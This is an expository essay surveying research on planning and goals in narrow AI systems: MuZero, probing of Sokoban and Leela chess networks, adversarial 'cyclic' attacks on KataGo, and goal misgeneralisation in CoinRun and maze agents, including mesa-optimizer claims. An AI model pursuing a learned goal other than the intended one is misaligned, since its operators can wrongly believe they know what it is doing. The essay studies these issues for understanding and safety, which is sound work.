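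AlphaZero's designers wrote its search and supplied the rules of each game, which the program uses to work out the position after each move and to recognise when a game is over. They did not write the plans it makes with them. Cicero's designers also gave their Diplomacy program a planner, but did not write its plans.

### MuZero's learned rules

MuZero, developed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, keeps the search but replaces the supplied rules with a model of the game that it learned from play. The model has three parts. A representation function turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last few frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives the move probabilities and the value for any hidden state. A simulation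 can therefore run many moves deep without consulting the game.

MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the current position in the game. Deeper in the tree, its search can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

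Training only requires the network to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board and can leave out whatever doesn't affect them. The system therefore has a world model in a rather limited sense, since it can predict what matters for its score but may represent nothing else about the game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In 42 of 57 Atari games, it also beat the previous best system trained without a model. Its learned model remained reliable in Go searches of 10 seconds per move, though training had used searches of about a tenth of a second.

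Search helped less in the Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this may be because the model was less accurate there. Scores improved slightly with more simulations, but levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still did well with a single simulation, which means playing the move the network rates highest without looking ahead. The researchers suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training.

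That could mean that the network had learned to look ahead internally, or that it had stored the conclusions of many past searches as habits and no longer needed to look ahead. Either could produce good play, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which is true.

### Plans that nobody programmed: the Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

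The agent is a DRC, a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training was model-free, meaning that it learned from rewards without a model of the game or a search routine. The design could still allow it to plan, because the network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries some of its internal activity over to the next move. Earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels when they get extra time before moving. This suggests planning, although a set of complicated rules of thumb might have the same effect.

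Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model, which would have ruled out this agent. Dropping that requirement makes the definition easier to meet, but it seems fair because the dispute is about what the network does, not whether a programmer explicitly labelled part of it as a model.

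To look for plans, the researchers first had to guess what a plan would consist of. They chose two facts about each square of the grid: whether the agent will step onto it later in the level, and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it, and in which direction. Each fact has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. The correct values are known only after the agent has finished playing, because they describe its future moves.

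They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these answers from the network's internal activity. The probe for a square takes as input only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and it has 160 adjustable weights. A probe this small could hardly work out a route by itself. For comparison, they trained other probes on the raw board. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes with macro F1, which counts the five answers equally, so a probe can't score well by always answering "never". The probes trained on the network's activity scored far higher than those trained on the raw board.

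The answers for the whole grid form connected arrows that mostly lead from boxes to targets. These arrows change while the network is running. In one level they first followed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the agent changed which target it would push a box to. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once.

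The agent's plans improved when it had extra time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes. With each batch of passes, the probes more accurately predicted what the agent would later do. There is no obvious reason for a stored habit to improve in this way.

The arrows might still be a by-product with no effect on the agent's behavior, so Bush and colleagues changed them and watched what the agent did. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in one type of level and for a box in the other. They designed 25 levels of each type and expanded each set to 200 with rotations and reflections. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity on the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the right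 direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, learned pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's path, learned pattern | Box's path, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
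| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are very strong for the agent's own path but weaker for boxes, especially in the first layer, where the learned pattern succeeded a little over half the time and random patterns almost a third of the time. The random results also varied widely between sets of patterns, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Even so, the gap between learned and random patterns is hard to explain unless the network uses the learned patterns to decide where to go. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also shifted to fit the change.

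The last piece of evidence comes from copies of the network saved after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that performed better with extra thinking time were the ones in which the probes could read a plan well.

Evaluation has the weakest support of the three conditions in this study. Bush and colleagues argue for it mainly from examples in which the agent drops a bad route, and a skeptic could suspect that they picked the examples that looked most like reconsideration. They also leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits this network unusually well, because the network's internal activity is laid out as a grid that matches the board.

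### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The mechanism behind those second thoughts is now partly known. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another DRC network trained on Sokoban and found that they could read its plans without any probes. The network's activity consists of channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Many of them, which the researchers call path channels, stand for a direction. If the "right" channel for boxes has a high value at a square, a box that reaches that square will go right.

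They labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels and tested the labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 points.

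The network starts its plan by marking a few squares next to the boxes and the targets. The weights that connect these channels then extend each mark one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Extensions in a straight line are stronger than turns, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Where the path meets a wall, the network produces a negative value that stops it.

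The negative value also prunes paths. The weights that spread a path across the board also spread the negative value back along it, which erases the last few steps and sometimes the whole path, so that an alternative can grow in its place. Programmers call this backtracking, and it is a standard part of many search programs, but nobody programmed it into this network.

If two good routes remain, the network settles on one. Channels for different directions on the same square suppress each other, so the slightly more active route soon shuts off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

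This is much better evidence of evaluation than a picture of a changing arrow. It also makes the Sokoban network look more like Bratman's idea of a planner than a chess program does. The network keeps a plan for a second box in separate long-term channels while it deals with the first. Once it has settled on a route for the next few moves, it suppresses the alternatives, which is at least a simple form of treating a question as closed.

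Some of the weights amount to a partial model of the game, since they encode which square a box will reach after a push in each direction. The training was model-free, but the network learned part of a model anyway. (A theorem about when capable agents must contain a world model comes up in the later section on generality.)

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They argue partly that the path channels behave like a set of values, with targets as a source of positive activity and obstacles as a source of negative activity. These values don't quite match the training reward, which included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, because the path channels don't record how long a path is. The agent prefers short routes because a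 short path usually connects a box to a target before a long one can. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

The significance of the word "mesa-optimizer" is debatable. The network certainly contains a process that builds, rejects and selects routes, but whether that process has a goal, or just a way of connecting boxes to targets, seems partly a question of vocabulary. The explanation is also incomplete, since 21 of the channels still have no clear meaning. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately, so the finding is not limited to one training run.

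### Look-ahead in a chess network

Unlike the small Sokoban agents, which researchers trained to study planning, Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine built to win games. It normally combines a neural network with a tree search like AlphaZero's. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network takes one position as input and, in a single run, gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

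Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where looking ahead would matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, because there would be no reason to expect it to represent the correct continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. Viewed alone, the first move seems to lose a knight for nothing. If the network looks ahead, it should contain some trace of the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

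This is fairly easy to check because the network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and handles each of the 64 squares separately, as a language model handles words. Jenner and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They slightly altered each position, for example by adding or removing one piece, choosing a change that affected Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. If Leela's answer gets much worse, that square held information the answer depended on.

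They measured the damage in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching that square reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

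Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from one place to another. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When the researchers cut that link, which is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, and seem to work out what the piece would attack from its future square. When the researchers blocked those heads from reading the future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

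Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

The result is more surprising because Leela's developers trained this version of the network to reproduce the search results of an earlier model. Butlin would not count a network that purely copies a planner as an agent. Yet training on search results apparently led this network to develop some look-ahead, which is a reason not to judge a network by its training alone.

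Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the look-ahead works. They selected unusually complicated positions, and the network may rely on simple heuristics in most others. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the square of the first move in 83% of the puzzles they kept, against 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where it landed elsewhere. Chess may also reward looking ahead more than most tasks do.

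Jenner and colleagues also examined only one line of play, the correct one. This limit matters more for the definition of planning, because planning involves comparing possible continuations as well as looking ahead along one.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that the same network compares alternative lines of play. He collected 609 positions in which it gave about even odds to two different first moves, each with its own continuation. When he disrupted the square of the third move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network were comparing the two lines by where they lead. The effects were smaller than those for single lines.

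Cruz also tested for look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The fifth move often affected the network's choice. Traces of the seventh were faint, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from this network than from a random one, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head that carries information from the third move to the first sometimes does the same for the fifth, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different depths.

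The results varied greatly with the type of position. That head was very important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and much less important otherwise, though it also mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz admits he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The two may overlap, since a network that recognises "rook on h4, checkmate" as a pattern in a position that doesn't exist yet is doing much of what a planner does. But the evidence that Leela compares alternatives is clearly weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where researchers can see one route suppress another.

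### Solutions that the network finds and rejects

A network that looks ahead correctly might still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", alongside 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

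Some of the failures look surprising for such a strong player. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles the correct line ends in checkmate, and about half of those mates take only two moves by the winning side. The network also estimates the value of positions, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move as better than the one after the move it chose.

The look-ahead itself seems to have worked. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns, though somewhat weaker. The square of the third move was still unusually important, and a probe could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

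Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which in chess means protecting one's own king and avoiding risk. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safety. When the researchers shifted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

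This supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network bolder should help with puzzles in general. On a separate set of ordinary puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had got right, where there was no correct answer to forget. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

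Sandmann and colleagues ruled out another possibility, that training had taught the network to prefer the wrong moves, by running Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The preference for safety is probably a habit that helps in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it hurts. With enough search, the complete engine recovers the solutions.

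This shows that Bush and colleagues' third condition for planning, that plans influence actions, can be partly met. In Leela, other tendencies sometimes override the look-ahead. Someone who found the look-ahead and predicted the move from it would often be wrong on these puzzles. A tester who saw only the bad moves might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network could not find the good ones, which is more worrying for safety.

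### Beating a superhuman planner at Go

Go programs provide a different kind of counter-evidence. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that combines a network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs its researchers trained solely to beat KataGo. In the most successful method, called the cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to predict.

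More search did not remove the weakness. The attack could still win when KataGo made ten million visits per move, over ten thousand times as many as AlphaZero made in training. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A newly adapted cyclic attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added positions from the new attacks to the training, and the researchers adapted their attacker again. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. The attacks succeeded less often than they had against the undefended program, so the training helped somewhat, but as of 2024 it had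 not removed the weakness, which involves positions that human players handle easily.

KataGo plans by searching through future moves, as its programmers designed it to do. The trouble is more likely in the evaluations that the search relies on. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging over many positions tends to cancel out a network's errors. That works if the errors differ from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges every position that contains a certain kind of ring, the average will be wrong too, and the search will help only if it reaches the capture itself.

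A planner can be far better than any human in ordinary play and still have a blind spot that an amateur could learn to exploit. Such a blind spot might help people oppose the system, but it also makes the system riskier to rely on.

### What the plans are made of

Some narrow systems plan. AlphaZero and MuZero do so because people built them to, while the Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone. Leela's network looks ahead in difficult positions and probably compares alternatives. This evidence doesn't show that narrow systems generally plan, because it comes from games with clear rules, where looking ahead helps. Researchers would need to examine a driving policy or a video recommender to know whether it plans too.

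All of these plans consist of moves within the system's own domain. MuZero's model predicts only what is relevant to its play and score. The Sokoban network's path channels can represent a direction for a box or the player, but it is hard to see how they could represent a human operator. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that lengthen its paths, it solved a 40-by-40 level with a longer plan that still consisted of walking around and pushing boxes.

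## Goals: given by designers, learned in training or set by the system

The Sokoban network builds and rejects routes, but that doesn't tell us where its goals come from. People say a system "has a goal" in at least three situations, which a warehouse robot can illustrate. If an operator types in a shelf number and the robot drives there, the operator supplied the goal. If the right shelf was always in a lit aisle during training, the robot may have learned to head for lit aisles, which nobody asked for. If the robot spends idle time choosing shelves to practise driving to, it sets its own goals.

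The claim that narrow systems set no goals is about the practising robot. The robot that heads for lit aisles is probably more worrying, because its operators could wrongly believe for months that they knew what it was doing.

### Goals as an input

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy for a single reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a goal g as well as the current state s, and its action depends on both. In the simplest version the reward is

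R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

so one network can learn to reach many goals. Failures are useful too. If the robot sets out for shelf 12 and ends up at shelf 30, the training algorithm can reuse the trip as a successful example of reaching shelf 30.

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trained policy depends on the goal it receives. An encoder, which is part of the network, maps each position to a point in a learned space where distances partly reflect the length of the route. The policy receives the direction and distance from the robot's point to the target's in this space. The researchers used these instead of the target's raw coordinates because the straight line to a target may run through a wall.

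In one test, a simulated wheeled robot drove through a U-shaped maze. Three trained policies attempted 42 start-goal pairs, with four initial headings for each pair, and succeeded 45.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed only the direction they supplied, success fell to 0.2%. In another task, where a robot pushes a puck to a target, the same reversal cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still often touched the puck.

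This is strong evidence that the goal input steers the network. The operator can send the robot elsewhere by changing that one input, which is about as close as a neural network comes to Lewis's picture of a machine that has only instructions. The designers decide what can be a goal, because they wrote the function that picks out the part of the state a goal can concern, such as the position of the robot or the puck.

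Most narrow systems have no such input, and their designers express the goal once, in the reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. Rewards get their meaning from how they rank policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves the goal unchanged.

Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, cannot express every goal. Abel and Ho discuss a theorem that, for any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a robot repeatedly passes two doorways in turn and may keep left at both or right at both, but must not mix. To make left-left better than left-right, left must earn more than right at the second doorway. But to make right-right better than right-left, right must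 earn more than left there, so no Markov reward can do both.

Designers can avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the robot's history. But the theorem still means that the usual way of writing down a goal can fail before training starts. Even when the reward is exactly right, the trained network may pursue a different goal.

### Design objectives and learned goals

A design objective is what people built or trained a system to do well at. A learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour is actually directed at. Evolution illustrates the difference. It selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that people tend to care more about things like food and love.

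A system might also do well at its design objective without understanding it. Insects presumably don't understand the complex societies they contribute to, but evolution gave them the right instincts. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Some AI safety researchers have thought it probably describes AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2.

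OpenAI Five was clearly good at Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that its opponents abandoned. How much it understood is harder to judge, but there is some evidence.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for subgoals inside the network. Its designers had given it no subgoals to choose from and no search routine, but they had made distant rewards count for a lot. The discount factor was 1 − 1/6300 per step of about 0.13 seconds, so a reward 14 minutes away still counted roughly 37% as much as an immediate one. The researchers trained small extra networks, called decoders, to predict coming events, such as the destruction of a particular tower, from OpenAI Five's internal memory. The decoders could often predict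 these events 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. In another, the predicted attack disappeared when an enemy came to defend the tower.

This makes it less likely that OpenAI Five only reacted to each moment, but it is far from showing that the network understood its objectives. The decoders also learned to predict when the enemy would destroy a building, which can't be a goal of the team that owns it. Some of the decoded information may therefore be a forecast of the game rather than a plan for it. Raiman and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the network's memory would make the team attack a different tower, whereas Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on the Sokoban agent's routes. OpenAI Five could still have competence without comprehension, though I am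 less confident of that than I would be for an image classifier.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun, the game Ward and colleagues used to test for intent, became the standard example of a learned goal after Langosco and colleagues experimented with it. Their agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training always lay next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

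They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. This can happen when another target coincides with the reward throughout training, particularly if that target is easier to learn. The reward had no flaw, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same amount, so nothing in training favoured the goal the designers intended.

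The agent still picks up many coins because they often lie in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A tester who looked only at the success rate could easily have concluded that the agent was a mediocre coin collector.

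Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself rather than only as a means of opening chests.

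More varied training can reduce the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere. The problem was harder to remove in mazes, where agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

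These fixes require designers to guess which targets the network might confuse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a method that relies less on guessing, which concentrates training on the levels with the most regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the best it could have got there. If only one level in a thousand separates the coin from the wall, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, and ordinary training may never correct it. Training on high-regret levels will keep returning to the rare level where the agent runs past the coin. In tests on small grid worlds, this kind of training was more robust than randomising the levels, though it didn't find the ideal policy every time.

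### Moving a goal inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined in some detail the internals of one of the maze agents, a network of 3.5 million weights that had learned to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. In the tests it could be anywhere, and the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

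Distances in the maze partly predicted whether the network went to the cheese or the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it.

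They then found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, whose activity marks where the cheese is. To test these channels, they replaced their activity with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's moves mostly, though not only, through the cheese's location.

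In the most striking experiment, the researchers changed only one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. They chose a square in the maze and set the number for that square to a high value in a channel that tracks the cheese. The network often headed for that part of the maze instead of the real cheese. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to make into targets, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers didn't find.

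The researchers could also weaken the network's pursuit of the cheese and strengthen its pull toward the top right corner. They recorded the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar adjustment drew the network to the top right, though reversing it didn't weaken that pull. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the top-right one worked at the same time without interfering with each other. Because its targets can be adjusted separately, the network seems to have something more like a set of competing goals than a single aim.

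### Cues or goals

A sceptic could say that all these agents follow cues, moving towards yellow things or nearby cheese as a moth moves towards a lamp, and that the word "goal" adds nothing to this description.

Some of the evidence fits this description well. The agent in the key game sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the screen displays in a corner. The maze network's sensitivity to straight-line distance also looks more like a response to what is in view than a calculation about routes. When Langosco and colleagues gave CoinRun an end wall that the agent could pass through, the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. But a second part of the system, the critic, learns to estimate how promising a situation is, and it gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's behavior therefore seems better described as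 continuing to go right than as heading for a destination.

Abel and Ho describe a test that psychologists use to tell goals from habits. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and then the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, its behaviour depended on the water being there, which is evidence of a goal. The CoinRun agent would fail this test, since it keeps running to where the coin used to be. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the rat can find out that the old place is dry, whereas the agent's weights no longer change after training, so it can't learn from a failed run. The maze network does better, because it often goes to cheese in a new place without further training.

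Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction mathematical by calculating how likely it is that a path came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a "device" that follows a fixed rule without optimising anything. In a small grid world, the probability of an agent was 0.9999 for a path to where the goal used to be, but only about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a sequence of moves and got stuck when it started elsewhere. So pursuing the wrong target is measurably different from pursuing none. But the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, and they didn't run it on CoinRun.

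The largest experiment on the question is Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first. If the choices are coherent, each object should have a score such that

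P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. The researchers fitted scores to some of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the other pairs.

Training did not require this consistency. The scores also showed the effects of each agent's earlier training. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will favour.

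An agent that only responded to cues of different strengths would also rank objects consistently, so coherent preferences don't refute the sceptic. How an agent pursues its target is better evidence. A moth that had to solve a new maze to reach each lamp would be doing more than reacting to light. The maze network finds its way to the cheese through layouts it has never seen, and when researchers shift its internal marker for the target, it often finds its way to the new spot. Responding to cues probably explains how these agents pick a target, but only part of how they pursue it. The sceptic's account is most convincing for CoinRun, where the agent has little to do except run right and jump.

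None of this requires the agents to search through plans internally, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that theirs do. A network can have a learned goal without planning, just as DQN could act for an outcome without planning.

### Subgoals and practice goals

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level of the system chooses what a lower level should do next. The classic version is the options framework, where an option is a skill that runs for a while before control returns to the higher level. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the example of foraging, in which the higher level picks a patch of trees and the lower level approaches a tree and picks the fruit. He stresses that the same reward function applies whichever option the system chooses. The system can therefore choose how to get the fruit, but the reward function determines whether fruit is worth getting.

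Later designs let the higher level produce subgoals instead of choosing from a set of skills. In HIRO, a subgoal is a change in the state, such as moving a certain distance to one side. In FeUdal Networks, a "manager" gives a "worker" a direction in a space that the network has learned. People would struggle to list such a manager's possible subgoals in advance, though training on the designers' reward still shapes which ones it produces.

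Other systems choose goals for practice. During training, Swaminathan and colleagues' robots pursue waypoints as well as their final goals. Every 25 steps, the program draws 32 candidates from a pool of 512 states the robot recently visited, and picks the one its encoder scores as best aligned with the final goal. Waypoints help when the final goal is too hard to reach at first. A simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze never reached its goal without waypoints, and reached it 8.4% of the time on average with them, though the rate varied widely between training runs. In an open room, where the robot could go straight to the goal, waypoints only slowed learning.

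The program was not very good at choosing waypoints. In one test, 77.7% of the draws contained a state on a shortest path to the goal, but the program chose such a state in only 12.9% to 18.8% of cases, against 8.3% for picking at random. The researchers also tried a generator that could propose places the robot had never been, though these were still positions in the same maze. In a maze with a gateway that the robot rarely found, the generator raised average success from 27.1% to 52.0%.

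An agent that generates its own targets may generate impossible ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets and use a separate estimator to assess whether each one is reachable. The estimator can reject targets that are infeasible or that no longer make sense in a new environment.

### Rules for choosing goals

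Several research groups have rewarded agents for progress, so that they choose to practise whatever they are currently getting better at. The groups chose this reward because an agent that always picks the easiest goal learns nothing, while one that picks whatever it predicts worst can get stuck in front of something random, such as static on a television.

Gershman proposes a more general rule. For a goal g, let V be the reward the agent can really expect if it pursues g, and V̂ its current estimate of that reward. The agent should choose the goal with the largest expected prediction error, which works out as

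U = V − V̂

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the rule works.

| Possible goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door the robot already reaches reliably | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A door it could reach more often than it estimates | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot goes for the middle door. As it improves, its estimate rises, U shrinks to zero, and the robot switches to another goal. Making every state rewarding wouldn't help the agent cheat, because its estimates would rise to match.

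However, the agent has to anticipate V before learning what V is, and Gershman says the proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. If it worked, it would go further than hierarchical reinforcement learning, because choosing g changes the reward itself, while an option only changes what the agent does under a fixed reward. Gershman compares this to deciding to have a baby, which changes what a person finds rewarding.

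But he also concedes that any such two-level problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one-level problem with a larger description of the state. The same machine can therefore be described as choosing its own goals or as following one fixed rule in a more complicated world. This is the same disagreement as the one between Bengio and Lewis.

### Who fixes the possible goals

It is more useful to ask what the possible goals are about, and who decided that.

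| System | What a goal can be | Who or what fixes the possibilities | What picks the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned robot in use | A position of the robot or an object | Designers | The operator |
| CoinRun agent | Whatever went along with reward in training | The training levels and the network's biases | Training, once |
| HIRO | A change in the state | Designers, who define the state | The higher level |
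| FeUdal Networks | A direction in a learned space | Training | The manager |
| Swaminathan and colleagues' robot in practice | A place it has visited | Designers and its own experience | A fixed scoring rule |
| Gershman's proposed agent | Any state in a given space | Designers | Expected prediction error |

Narrow systems can set goals in the sense of choosing targets that no person chose for them. In every case here, though, the system chooses from a space of goals that designers defined or that training built out of the task. Such a space can be enormous and can contain goals its designers would hate, so the limit that matters is what the space describes. A robot whose goals are positions in a maze can choose a bad position, but it can't choose a goal about the people who run the maze, because no position represents them.

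Learned goals are the most likely to surprise people. Nobody decided that the CoinRun agent should run right or that the key collector should hoard keys. The designers chose the levels, which determined these goals together with the network's biases. Even so, both goals involved features of the game, and Brown and Young's agents extended their preferences to unfamiliar objects only through colours and shapes.

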